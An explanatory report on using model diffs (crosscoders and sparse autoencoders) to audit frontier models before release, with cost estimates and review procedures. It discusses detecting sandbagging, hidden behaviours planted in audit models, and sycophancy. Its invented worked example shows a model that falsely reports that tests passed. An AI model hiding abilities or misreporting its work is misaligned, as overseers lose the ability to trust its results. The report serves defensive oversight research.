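Laboratories routinely compare new models with their predecessors on fixed measures of behaviour. When Anthropic audited Sonnet 5, for instance, it ran about 2,900 investigations on each model and found Sonnet 5 slightly easier to manipulate with harmful system prompts than Sonnet 4.6. In multi-turn tests, Anthropic noticed that Opus 5, unlike Opus 4.8, sometimes gave longer and more detailed answers than is desirable in conversations about harm reduction.

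Fixed tests can also produce something close to a diff between checkpoints. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic looked for tasks on which the model had become worse during training, which could mean that it was hiding its abilities. The researchers flagged a task if the 30th-percentile score for an earlier checkpoint was higher than the 70th-percentile score for a later one. Of about 200 tasks, 8 were flagged, few enough to check by hand, unlike a million latents. The researchers found harmless explanations for six, such as more frequent refusals. They didn't fully understand the other two, both on chemical, biological or nuclear topics, but judged after a cursory investigation that they were probably benign.

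### Other laboratories

It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or other developers diff models internally before release. OpenAI replays past conversations to measure misbehaviour rather than differences between models in general. Google DeepMind's diffing agents are closer to the proposal, but the company presented them as research, not as part of a release review.

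## What a diff costs at frontier scale

No laboratory appears to have published what it costs to train a crosscoder on two frontier models, so any figure is an estimate. The most detailed published figures are for much smaller models. Jiralerspong and Bricken collected the activations for each pair of models in about 24 hours on three Nvidia H100 GPUs. Training each crosscoder then took about 24 hours on one H100. Labelling the latents took roughly 500,000 queries to Claude Opus 4.1 per experiment. These figures leave out preliminary experiments and tuning.

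A frontier diff has the same four costs: running both models to collect activations, training the dictionary, storing or streaming the activations, and labelling and testing the latents. These costs grow at different rates, and dictionary training is usually the one that becomes unmanageable.

### A worked example

Running a model takes about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) per active parameter per token. Active parameters are those the model uses for a given token. For N active parameters and T tokens,

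operations per model ≈ 2 × N × T

With an encoder and a decoder vector per latent for each model, a one-layer crosscoder with D latents and activations of d numbers has 4 × d × D parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, two to compute the reconstruction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters:

operations for the crosscoder ≈ 6 × 4dD × T

The inputs below are all assumptions, because developers of closed models often keep the real numbers secret. Templeton and colleagues, for example, withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet for competitive and safety reasons.

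| Quantity | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Active parameters in each model (N) | 200 billion |
| Numbers per activation (d) | 16,384 |
| Latents in the crosscoder (D) | 16.8 million |
| Tokens of text (T) | 1 billion |
| Training run of the new model | 5 × 10²⁶ operations |

The formulas then give:

- running both models: 2 × 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹ = 8 × 10²⁰ operations
- size of the crosscoder: 4 × 16,384 × 16.8 million ≈ 1.1 trillion parameters
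- training the crosscoder: 6 × (1.1 × 10¹²) × 10⁹ ≈ 6.6 × 10²¹ operations
- activations at 16 bits (2 bytes) per number: 2 models × 16,384 × 2 bytes × 10⁹ ≈ 66 terabytes

The first and third items add up to 7.4 × 10²¹ operations, or about 0.0015% of the training run. If each GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of an H100's nominal speed, the job would take about 5,100 GPU-hours, or about five hours on 1,000 GPUs. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $15,000.

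Training the crosscoder takes eight times as much computing as running the two models it describes. It has nearly three times as many parameters as the two models together use on each token, and training takes three times as many operations per parameter as running does. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory per parameter, so this crosscoder would occupy about 18 terabytes, the entire memory of some 220 H100s. With only 131,072 latents, as in Jiralerspong and Bricken's experiments, training the crosscoder would take 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, far less than running the models.

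### More text, more layers, more latents

The answer depends heavily on how thorough the diff is. Each row below changes the example as described and leaves the other assumptions alone.

| Diff | Operations | Share of training run | Days on 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, 1 billion tokens | 7.4 × 10²¹ | 0.0015% | 0.2 |
| The same, with three crosscoders | 2.1 × 10²² | 0.004% | 0.6 |
| One layer, 16 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10²³ | 0.02% | 3 |
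| One layer, 100 billion tokens | 7.4 × 10²³ | 0.15% | 21 |
| 4 layers, 100 billion tokens | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 0.5% | 79 |
| 100 layers, 100 billion tokens | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 13% | 1,900 |
| The same, with ten times as many latents | 6.6 × 10²⁶ | 132% | 19,000 |

The second row matters because repeat runs of the same design found different latents, and pooling three runs adds almost no compute at this scale. Extra layers add much more. The models process the text only once however many layers the auditor records, but every layer needs its own encoder and decoder vectors. Training 100 separate crosscoders takes the same number of operations as training a single one that spans all 100 layers with the same number of latents. Lindsey and colleagues point out this equivalence for autoencoders and crosscoders within one model.

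If the number of latents also grows with the number of layers, both the computation and the parameter count grow with the square of the number of layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) ran into this in *Gemma Scope 2* when they trained dictionaries spanning several layers of Google's Gemma 3 models. They brought the computation back to roughly linear growth with sparse kernels, programs that skip the latents at zero. The parameter count still grew with the square, so they split each dictionary across many devices.

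Sparse kernels would also reduce the compute needed for a one-layer diff. If 200 of 16.8 million latents are active on a token, nearly all of a conventional decoder's multiplications are by zero. Skipping them would save about half the crosscoder's compute, because the encoder has as many parameters as the decoder and still has to check every latent.

Few auditors would want to diff all 100 layers. McDougall and colleagues trained their crosscoders on four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. Those crosscoders compare layers within one model rather than across two, but a similar spread seems reasonable for a diff. At 100 billion tokens, a four-layer diff would take about half a percent of the compute of the assumed training run.

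Many releases reuse an existing pretrained model and redo only the post-training, so a comparison with the full training run can also understate the diff's relative compute. If post-training takes 5 × 10²⁴ operations, 1% of the full run (another assumption), a one-layer diff on 100 billion tokens takes about 15% as much compute as the training it is meant to check. The same diff on 1 billion tokens takes 0.15%, a negligible amount for a laboratory.

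### Checking the assumptions against published work

Templeton and colleagues trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, so there is a precedent for one with 16.8 million. But 65% of their latents were dead, which left only about 12 million live ones. In their dictionary of 1 million, only 2% were dead. An auditor who trains a dictionary of 16.8 million latents may therefore get fewer live ones than that.

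The crosscoder's total size is harder to match. Google DeepMind (2025) reports training over 1 trillion parameters in total for Gemma Scope 2, which covers five sizes of Gemma 3 model, up to 27 billion parameters. Its widest dictionaries have about 1 million latents. A single crosscoder in the example is about as large as that entire collection. Anthropic may well have trained something comparable internally, but it hasn't said so.

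One billion tokens looks low for a dictionary this wide. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of Gemma Scope 2, used 4 billion tokens for dictionaries with about 16,000 latents and 16 billion for those with 1 million. A latent needs to be active many times before training can settle its direction, so rare latents need more tokens, and much of what an auditor hopes to find is rare behaviour. The rows with 16 or 100 billion tokens are probably closer to what a careful frontier diff would need. Even 100 billion has some precedent, since Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024) mentions 100 billion data points in connection with the company's 2023 work on a one-layer toy model, although each took up only a kilobyte.

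Training a whole collection of dictionaries also takes more compute than the example. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 dictionaries, on models with at most 27 billion parameters, using over 20% of GPT-3's training compute. GPT-3 is usually estimated to have taken about 3 × 10²³ operations, so 20% is about 6 × 10²², or eight times what the least compute-intensive diff in the table takes.

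#### Do the formulas match real running times?

The formulas count arithmetic and ignore the time that GPUs spend waiting for data. The times Jiralerspong and Bricken reported were 13 to 30 times longer than the formulas predict. Running two models with 8 billion parameters each on 100 million tokens takes 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 2 GPU-hours at the speed assumed above, but they used about 72. Their crosscoder had 2.1 billion parameters and trained on 100,000 batches of 2,048 activation pairs, which should take a little under 2 hours but took about 24. These ratios are probably near the high end, because researchers running a small experiment once have little reason to optimise it.

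Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes the closest thing to a frontier test. The company collected activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters, while the model read 3 billion tokens. Each eight-GPU machine processed 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines finished in six hours, using about 480 GPU-hours. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its parameters on each token, so the formula predicts roughly 130 GPU-hours. The actual job used less than four times that many, assuming GPUs of the same speed.

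Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on these activations, but the post doesn't report its width or cost. The post therefore confirms that collecting activations from a very large model is affordable, but doesn't show whether training the autoencoder, the most expensive step, is too. Lieberum and colleagues offer some reassurance about training, since one of their well-tuned runs kept its chips at about 51% of their theoretical speed.

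Even if a frontier diff were as inefficient as the small experiments, the version that needs the least compute would take only about 0.04% of the training run's GPU time. The 100-billion-token version would take over 4%, enough for someone at the laboratory to object.

### Storing or streaming the activations

An auditor can save the activations to disk before training the crosscoder, or feed them to it as the models produce them and then discard them. The 66 terabytes in the example, for 1 billion tokens, are practical to store. Goodfire's activations from Kimi K2 took up about 33 terabytes after compression, for one model and three times as many tokens.

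Storage grows with the amount of text and the number of layers. Storing one layer for 100 billion tokens takes 6.6 petabytes, and storing 100 layers takes about 655 petabytes. For comparison, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes for all of Gemma Scope 2.

Lieberum and colleagues stored activations because they wanted to retrain dictionaries at will, and they estimate that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them. This required fast disks, since training a single autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B without delays meant reading more than a gigabyte per second. Several training jobs shared one stream of data so that each didn't have to read the disks separately.

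They add that streaming becomes more attractive if the settings are known in advance, as they should be for a routine audit after the first few releases. A laboratory could then run both models once and train three crosscoders side by side on the same stream. If a training run fails, the models have to be run again. In the worked example, each rerun adds 8 × 10²⁰ operations to a job of 7.4 × 10²¹, or about 11%, so even a few failures would be tolerable.

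The order of the activations also matters, because consecutive tokens come from the same text and a dictionary trained on them in sequence can learn patterns that only reflect the order. Auditors therefore shuffle the activations. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled them in groups of about a million and suspected that a perfect shuffle would not help much, though they didn't test this. Auditors can shuffle groups that small without storing the whole dataset.

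### Labelling can cost more than training

Jiralerspong and Bricken used 500,000 queries, or about four per latent if spread over the whole dictionary. At that rate, labeling 16.8 million latents would take 64 million queries. If each query is 2,000 tokens long and goes to a model with 200 billion active parameters, the labeling would take about 5 × 10²² operations, seven times as many as collecting the activations and training the crosscoder on 1 billion tokens.

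There is little reason to label every latent, because a reviewer needs labels only for those that differ between the models. Labelling 10,000 of them takes about 38,000 queries, or 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. But the auditor has to choose those 10,000 from numerical data alone, before anyone knows what any of the latents represent.

Labeling a latent also requires examples of text that activates it. In 2024, Anthropic's pipeline searched 100 million tokens for the texts that most strongly activated each of several million latents, and randomly sampled texts that activated them more weakly. Anthropic had stored the model's activations, so it didn't need to run the model on the texts again, but the search had grown too large for a single job and took several passes over the data.

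Steering tests take little compute in comparison. Testing 1,000 latents on 30 prompts at five strengths, with answers of 500 tokens, means generating 75 million tokens, or another 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The tests will take longer than you would expect from that count because, as Goodfire explains, a model can read many tokens of an existing text at once but has to write new ones in sequence, which is much slower per token. Diffs that use fresh answers from the new model instead of existing text are slower for the same reason. These estimates exclude the hours people spend reading the results.

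### The price of reusing an autoencoder

A laboratory that can reuse a sparse autoencoder only has to run the two models and the autoencoder's encoder. With the same N, d and D, this takes about 1.9 × 10¹² operations per token for the two models together. Averaging each latent's strength requires far less text than learning the latents does. On an assumed 10 million tokens, the whole comparison takes 1.9 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 13 GPU-hours. That is nearly 400 times fewer operations than the least compute-intensive crosscoder diff. The laboratory also doesn't have to store the activations, since a running average per latent and model fits in less than 200 megabytes.

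A laboratory first has to train the autoencoder, which takes about half as much compute as training a crosscoder with the same number of latents and tokens. But it can reuse the autoencoder for many comparisons, and Anthropic has already trained autoencoders on some of its new models for other parts of its audits. Once a laboratory has the autoencoder, comparing two checkpoints of the same model takes almost no additional compute.

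Continuing to train an old autoencoder that no longer fits takes an intermediate amount of compute. McDougall and colleagues adapted autoencoders from the pretrained Gemma 3 models to the chat versions this way, and found that it sped up training and kept the two sets of latents comparable. They also initialized their multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones, which shortened training. A laboratory could similarly start from the crosscoder from its last audit, although nobody seems to have measured how much compute this would save between two frontier releases.

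### Weeks between releases, and few people to do the work

Computing power is unlikely to stop a laboratory from running a one-layer diff, but time may. Anthropic's system cards document five models between February and the end of June 2026, about one a month. A diff that takes three weeks on 1,000 GPUs would use up most of the month between models before anyone had read the latents. On 10,000 GPUs it would take about two days if the work divided perfectly, but each training step depends on the last, so each added GPU helps less. Those GPUs would also have to come from model training or from serving customers.

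The diff also has to run at a busy time, because it and every other test need the weights of the model that the laboratory intends to release, which exist only at the end of training. The laboratory could train the crosscoder on an earlier checkpoint and update it on the final one. This would let it do most of the work before training ends, but the crosscoder might describe the last stage of training less well, and nobody has examined that stage yet.

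The engineering is harder to speed up than the computation. In a June 2024 post, Anthropic wrote that engineering would be one of the major bottlenecks in interpretability research. Its first method for shuffling activations made every job read the entire dataset, so shuffling went from taking hours to taking days as the data grew, until a redesign solved the problem. The interpretability team had 18 members at the time, which gives a fair idea of how small the pool of experienced people was. The team was hiring, so it is surely larger by now.

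Goodfire had similar difficulties with Kimi K2. Software that runs large models efficiently merges unrelated texts into one batch and cuts long texts into pieces, so the engineers had to write code to trace every activation back to its token. They also had to copy activations off the GPUs without slowing down the model. A more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken close to a week instead of six hours.

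A laboratory does most of this work only once. After that, the work needed for another diff depends on how much the new model differs from the last. A new post-training run on the same pretrained model should need few changes to the pipeline. A new architecture may need new code to collect the activations, a new way of matching tokens, and new experiments to choose the layer and the dictionary's width. The people who can do this are presumably often the same people who run steering experiments and other checks of a model's internals, and Anthropic's audits have relied on those checks more than on diffs. At a laboratory with a small interpretability team, a full crosscoder diff before each release could easily displace some of those checks, but a comparison with an existing autoencoder probably would not.

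## From thousands of changed latents to a short list

After a crosscoder is trained, someone has to review its latents. If a laboratory uses a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) with 131,072 latents and reserves 5% of them for the new model, there are about 6,550 to review. At five minutes each, barely enough to read a few example texts and form an opinion, this takes 6,550 × 5 / 60 ≈ 546 hours, or nearly 14 weeks of full-time work for one person. A careful reviewer would also want to read the equally long list of latents reserved for the predecessor, because a safeguard that the new model has lost would appear there.

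*DECODE* (2026), which examines how automatic labelling goes wrong, calls manual inspection infeasible for dictionaries of the usual size, 16,384 to 262,144 latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken reached the same conclusion about their much shorter exclusive lists and narrowed them in stages:

| Latents remaining | Qwen | Llama | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the model | 6,553 | 6,553 | 6,533 | 6,533 |
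| Not dead | 5,929 | 5,178 | 6,505 | 6,532 |
| Not dead, and interpretable | 5,129 | 4,133 | 5,376 | 5,455 |
| Flagged by Claude | 251 | 351 | 185 | 276 |
| Presented as findings, with a clear steering effect | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

At five minutes each, reviewing the flagged latents takes 15 to 29 hours per list, which one person can manage in a week. Most of the time saved comes from Claude's flagging, which removed more than 90% of the interpretable latents on every list, so a mistake is most likely to go unnoticed at that step.

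### Dead latents and latents without a good label

Removing dead latents is the easiest cut to defend and comes first, because a reviewer has nothing to read for them. This removed about 2,000 latents from the Llama–Qwen comparison, or 167 hours of reading, but only one of GPT-OSS's. However, a latent for a rare trigger also looks dead if the trigger never occurs in the sample. Before discarding these latents, an auditor could test them once on unusual material, such as attempts to break the model's safeguards.

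For the next cut, Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude write a provisional label for each latent from the ten texts that activated it most. They then gave Claude the label with 20 texts, ten that strongly activated the latent and ten random ones, and asked which texts matched. A latent counted as interpretable if Claude classified at least 16 correctly. Random guessing would achieve this about 0.6% of the time. Dropping the latents that failed removed another 1,845 from the Llama–Qwen lists and saved 154 hours.

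Passing this test is weak evidence that a label is precise. The label "text about China" would separate a censorship latent's texts from random ones well, but it omits the censorship. A latent whose label fails the test may still represent a real pattern that is hard to put into words, as a new kind of behaviour could easily be.

The scores also depend on which example texts the pipeline draws. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, used two small models and four kinds of score to measure how much of the variation in scores reflected lasting differences between latents. For the kind of score closest to Jiralerspong and Bricken's, the share was only 18% in one model and 7% in the other when the draw of examples changed. On three of the four scores, the ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by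 chance. Average scores barely moved, so a laboratory that monitored only the average would miss this instability.

Changing the model that wrote the labels mattered less, with shares of 75% and 85% for the same kind of score. In the user study in *C²R* (2026), GPT-5-mini matched human annotators 97.3% of the time, which is another reason not to attribute the instability to the judge. Even a model that applies a label much as a person would can produce an unstable score from a handful of texts. An auditor should therefore score each latent on several draws of texts and discard only the latents that fail repeatedly.

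### Ranking by the size of the change

The auditor next chooses sets of text that matter for the release, such as agent transcripts, medical questions and tests for deception. For each set, the auditor ranks the latents by how much their average strength has changed. Reading the top 100 on each of eight sets takes at most 67 hours, and less if the lists overlap.

However, an average over tokens favours common latents. Suppose a latent for colons is active on 5% of tokens and its strength there rises from 1.0 to 1.2, so its average rises by 0.01. A new latent for concealing an error is active at a strength of 50, but on only one token in 10,000. Its average rises by 0.005, so it ranks below the colon latent.

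Ranking by each latent's highest strength in a transcript would bring up the second latent. However, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) compared ways of summarising the latents active in a single answer and found, by inspection, that lists based on maximum strength captured the answer's general character far less reliably than lists based on summed strength. Reviewers looking for rare events could still use a ranking by maximum as a second list.

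### One description per turn

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026), a collection of preliminary results, explains why even the company's interpretability team finds latents hard to work with. An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes one token at a time, so a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations to interpret. Many of the latents are also "boring" because they concern syntax or the model's particular wording of a decision.

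The update proposes averaging the activations over a whole turn (one user message or one model answer) and training the autoencoder on the averages. Der and colleagues did this with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and allowed an average of 128 active latents per turn. For a 351-token answer, an ordinary autoencoder with the same limit per token produces about 45,000 activations, while the turn-averaged one produces about 128. Word-level detail varies from token to token and mostly averages out, but a topic or an attitude tends to persist through the answer.

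In one example, a user asks for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, and the model answers 95 instead of 88. The ordinary autoencoder's leading latents concern digits and arithmetic. The turn-averaged one has a latent for incorrect answers to this kind of puzzle, which would show a reviewer that the answer is wrong. Der and colleagues chose their published examples by hand, but they also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the two methods more systematically. It preferred the turn-averaged latents as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. When asked which of ten turns a set of latents described, it was right 74% of the time with the turn-averaged latents and 95% with the ordinary ones.

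Turn averages look well suited to finding changes in tone or honesty, including sycophancy, but they are a poor way to find one harmful command in an hour of coding, because a signal on a few tokens almost disappears in the average. Der and colleagues also trained a nested autoencoder, in which half the latents have to describe the turn and all of them together describe each token. It recovered the latent for wrong answers and described individual tokens almost as accurately as the ordinary autoencoder. For a diff, an auditor would need to train a similar dictionary on both models' turn averages. The turn-averaged autoencoder took only 1.5 hours to train on four H100 GPUs.

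### What a label leaves out

The list is now short enough to label each latent more carefully. The provisional labels summarise the texts that activate a latent, which may differ from what the latent makes the model do. Qwen's Communist Party latent was labelled as covering human rights in China, dissent and the persecution of activists and believers. Amplifying it makes Qwen produce propaganda, though the label alone might suggest a model that cares about dissidents. The latent that makes GPT-OSS identify itself as ChatGPT had a label about OpenAI as a research organisation or company.

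Such mismatches seem to be common. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent called DAFI that describes both what activates a latent and which words become more likely when the latent is stronger. In one illustration, a latent responds to words such as "cat" and "kitten" but promotes "cute" and "lovely". The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the latents that DAFI could describe reliably in both ways. Most of these experiments used a small dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, so the share may differ in a frontier model.

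DAFI also tests its labels more strictly. It writes prompts that should activate the latent and near misses that should not, so the label "text about China" would fail if ordinary travel writing about China left the latent inactive. It then revises the label, for up to ten rounds. This takes about 758,000 tokens per latent, compared with 13.3 million for Claude Code, a general coding agent, without a token budget. Labelling all 6,550 latents would take about 5 billion tokens. With a labelling model of 200 billion active parameters, that is about 2 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a quarter of the lowest estimate given earlier for a crosscoder diff. A laboratory could therefore label the whole list this way, and doing so before the safety screen would prevent some of the mistakes described below.

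Even a careful label may hold only for the kind of text the agent tested. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) cites earlier work in which text from a language with a non-Latin script activated largely different latents when it was rewritten in Latin letters. An auditor who has checked a deception latent only in English shouldn't assume that it also activates on deception in Hindi.

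### Grouping latents and matching them to safety topics

Several latents often cover one concept, and *DECODE* warns that the boundaries between them can be arbitrary. For example, two latents may each respond to some mathematical terms, split for no discernible reason. If an auditor groups latents that respond to similar texts and have similar effects, a reviewer can read one group instead of ten near-duplicates. Adding up the changes within a group also reveals shifts that are too small to rank highly in any single latent. However, a group's label can hide an unusual member, such as a latent for disabling tests among forty for Python code.

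The auditor then has a language model compare each label with a list of safety topics. Jiralerspong and Bricken asked Claude whether each latent related to harmful content or behaviour, giving examples such as prejudice, censorship, deception, jailbreaking, medical misinformation, violence and sexual content. This identifies latents whose subject is harmful, but an auditor needs to know whether the change in the model is harmful. That difference helps explain why 429 of the 602 latents flagged in the Llama–Qwen comparison concerned violence, sexual content or hacking.

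Labels that sound harmless are the more serious problem. The instructions to Claude included an example of a harmless latent, "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". A latent for gushing praise would look much like it, and the list of topics didn't mention sycophancy. Such a screen would probably also drop the latent for storytelling prose that rose in Opus 4.5 on tests of misaligned behaviour.

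Jiralerspong and Bricken's list of the ten latents closest to the sycophancy direction in Llama shows how this could happen. Besides the one about narcissistic personalities, the labels include sarcasm, blog-style writing, offers of help, business correspondence and marketing. None mentions flattery or agreeing with the user. The list for a direction that makes the model "evil" includes torture, manipulation and attempts to bypass safety measures. A topic screen would catch an increase in the "evil" latents but might well discard an increase in the sycophancy latents, even though that increase would resemble what happened with GPT-4o.

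A laboratory can reduce this risk by screening what each latent does as well as what activates it, and by adding past failures to the list of topics. It can also have a person review the latents that changed most, whatever their labels.

### AI agents as first reviewers

Claude flagged latents by answering a single question about each one. An agent could go further by choosing which latents to examine, testing them and reporting what it believes has changed. The best evidence on whether this works comes from single models, without a predecessor for comparison.

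In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) had an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 look for hidden behaviours in 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 such behaviours. The agent could always chat with the model, and the researchers tested one additional tool at a time. It could make ten guesses after each investigation. With chat alone, it identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time. The best tool, in which another model wrote varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. A tool that showed the agent sparse autoencoder latents helped little on any type of model, even though the researchers had used a language model to discard tokens whose latents had no common theme.

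They found that a tool can produce good evidence that the agent then fails to use. Agents sometimes called the tool too rarely, had trouble separating relevant evidence from noise, or saw relevant evidence without forming the right hypothesis. A ranked diff should help with the second problem, because it removes much of what the model has always done, but it may not help with the third. Haiku 4.5 is far weaker than the models available in late 2026, so the low success rate may already be out of date.

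Agents seem more dependable when they work on one latent at a time. Two researchers rated how well 40 of the explanations from Liu and colleagues connected a latent's trigger to its effect. Without seeing the automatic scores, they agreed with the automatic verdict on 95.0% and 92.5% of the explanations. When GPT-5.6 Sol replaced DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, it agreed on 80.4% of verdicts of this kind. A sensible division of labour would have agents test labels, form groups and run the steering experiments, while people decide which changes matter. The laboratory would also be wise to use a different developer's model for part of the work, if it can do so without exposing confidential data.

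### Steering the survivors and checking ordinary answers

Steering tests reduce the list further, since a latent that has no effect when steered in either direction is less urgent. Jiralerspong and Bricken found latents for Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19 in Qwen that were easy to interpret but had no clear effect when steered. They suspect these were small or merely correlated parts of broader latents. A latent could also show no effect because it works only together with others, or only in a situation the test prompts don't create. Auditors should therefore steer whole groups as well as single latents, using texts similar to those that activate them.

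Strong steering can also produce an effect that would never matter in practice. The ChatGPT latent made GPT-OSS mention ChatGPT reliably only after its text had started to become incoherent. The auditor therefore has to look for the behaviour in ordinary answers from both models, and the latent's example texts suggest where to look. If the behaviour appears equally often in the predecessor, the auditor can usually close the flag, but a small sample can lead to the wrong decision. A behaviour that occurs once in 5,000 answers has an 82% chance of not appearing in a sample of 1,000.

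The last step is to write up what remains and give each item to someone who can fix it. A useful record includes the label, the example texts, the steering results, the rate in both models, the decision and the name of the person responsible. It should describe the behaviour in words, because latent numbers will be different in a newly trained crosscoder and the next reviewer will need to recognise the same change.

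Even the shortened procedure takes time. Suppose the 251 latents flagged for Qwen form 60 groups, reading the steering results takes half an hour per group, and ten groups then need three hours of work on ordinary answers and an hour of writing:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Reading 251 flagged latents at 5 minutes each | 21 |
| Reviewing steering results for 60 groups | 30 |
| Checking ordinary answers for 10 groups | 30 |
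| Writing up 10 groups | 10 |
| Total | 91 |

These inputs are guesses, except for the 251 latents. Based on them, the work would take about a sixth of the original 546 hours, or a little over two weeks for one person.

### Ten latents or all of them

Reading only the ten largest changes on each set of text, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5, is much faster. Eight sets give at most 80 latents, which take under seven hours to read. A person sees every one, so a dull label is less likely to hide a change, but nobody looks at latents that rank below the top ten on every set.

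A relevant latent can rank far below the top ten. In the standard crosscoder that Jiralerspong and Bricken trained, a reviewer working down the lists at five minutes per latent would have needed 158 hours to reach the Communist Party latent, and 505 to reach one for partisan American politics, which ranked 6,063rd by relative norm. This ranking did not take into account what the texts were about, but on questions about Tiananmen Square, the party latent might well have been among the ten largest changes. Reading only the top ten works best when the auditor has chosen texts that bring out the problem, so, like an ordinary test suite, it depends partly on anticipating what might be wrong.

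Laboratories can use both methods. Automatic screening is practical for every latent, and people can still read the top ten on each set regardless of label. They should also check a random sample of the latents that the screen rejected. Reading 100 takes about eight hours. If none of them matters, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the rejected latents do. For Qwen's live latents, that still allows about 170 important ones. A larger sample would lower that limit, and finding even one important latent in the sample would be a good reason to revise the screen.

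### An invented latent, from flag to decision

This example and its numbers are invented. A laboratory compares a new model with its predecessor, and latent 4,117 appears on the list of latents exclusive to the new model. It is active on about one token in 3,000, so it isn't dead. Its provisional label, "closing sentences of technical status reports", matches 17 of 20 test texts. On records of coding work, it ranks 212th by change in average strength.

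A top-ten reading would miss this latent, and the first topic screen rejects it because status reports are harmless. An agent then examines the latent's effect and finds that it promotes phrases such as "all tests pass". The agent changes the label to "claims that a check succeeded", which matches the topic of deception, and groups the latent with two others that are active on commit messages and test results.

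A reviewer reads the examples and asks for a steering test on 30 coding tasks in which the program that runs the tests is missing. In one task, the unchanged model falsely claims that the tests passed. Amplifying the group to its usual maximum raises this to 21 tasks, and the model's writing remains coherent. Suppressing the group reduces it to zero.

To estimate how often users would encounter this, the reviewer runs both models on 2,000 similar tasks without steering. The predecessor makes a false claim in 6 of them (0.3%) and the new model in 38 (1.9%), a difference too large to attribute to chance. The reviewer reads all 44 answers to confirm that the claims are false.

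The investigation has taken the reviewer about a day. The release manager postpones the coding product and assigns the problem to the post-training team, which finds that a reward had favoured confident summaries. After the team corrects the reward and retrains the model, the rate falls to 5 in 2,000, and the laboratory adds the task to its standing tests. If the original counts had been 6 and 8, the reviewer would have closed the flag and kept the note for the next release.

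## How many alarms are false, and how to measure it

A flagged latent can be a false alarm for four reasons. The old model may have the concept too. The latent may be on the list by chance, because retraining the dictionary or the model with a different random seed would produce a different list. The label may be wrong. Or the label may be right and the change real but unimportant, as when a model starts to use more tables. Researchers have measured how often a supposedly new concept was already in the old model. They know less about chance and wrong labels, and very little about how many real changes are unimportant.

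### Concepts that both models have

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) compared the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B using a standard crosscoder with 73,728 latents. It classed 3,176 of them as "chat-only", meaning that each one's vector in the pretrained model was at most a fifth as long as its vector in the chat model. The paper then showed two ways the sparsity penalty can make a concept that both models have look exclusive to the chat model.

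They call one of these Complete Shrinkage. For each model, training balances the error that a latent leaves against a penalty on its contribution. If a concept is present at size a and the latent contributes x, training minimises roughly

(a − x)² + λx

The minimum is at x = a − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. If λ = 8 and a concept has size 10 in the new model and 3.5 in the old one, the latent contributes 6 to the new model's reconstruction and nothing to the old model's. Its vector for the old model has length zero, so the latent looks completely exclusive to the new model, although the old model has the concept at about a third of the strength.

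The other artifact is Latent Decoupling. If both models represent refusal in the same direction, the crosscoder can learn one shared latent with a vector of length 1 in each model, for a penalty of strength × (1 + 1). It can also learn two exclusive latents, one per model, that are active together, for a penalty of strength × 1 + strength × 1. The reconstruction and the penalty are the same in both cases, so training does not favor the shared latent.

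Splitting a shared concept into two exclusive latents can take fewer latents than describing it accurately. Suppose both models refuse some of the same requests, and each also refuses some that the other accepts. An accurate description needs three latents, one for the shared refusals and one for each model's own. Two exclusive latents achieve the same loss, but the one that looks new then represents new behavior on only some of the texts that activate it. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a latent exclusive to the pretrained model pointed in almost the same direction. About 60% of the pairs were active mostly on different texts, which suggests that the two models use the same concept in different circumstances. An auditor would want to know about that difference, but it would be wrong to call it a new concept.

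#### Latent Scaling

To detect both artifacts, the researchers ask how well a supposedly new latent explains the old model's activations. They take the latent's vector from the new model and find the multiplier that fits the old activations best:

β_old = the β that minimises Σ ‖β × strength × new vector − old activation‖²

They compute β_new in the same way from the new model's activations, then take the ratio β_old / β_new. A ratio near 0 means the concept really is specific to the new model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally.

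For example, suppose a latent has a vector of length 1 and is active on 100 tokens, always at strength 1. The new model has the concept at size 5 on all 100 tokens, so β_new is 5. The old model has it at size 5 on 80 of them and not at all on the rest, so β_old is 4. The ratio is 0.8, so the auditor can remove the latent from the list of new concepts.

The ratio doesn't show which artifact caused a false alarm, so the researchers repeat the calculation separately with two parts of the old activation. A shrunken concept would be in the part that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and a decoupled one would be in the part that it did reconstruct. The whole test takes about six hours on one H100 for a model of this size.

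Latent Scaling requires both models to represent the same concepts with the same directions, which is roughly true of a model and its fine-tuned version. If the new model was pretrained from scratch, the auditor would first have to translate vectors between the two models, and a poor translation would make a shared concept look new.

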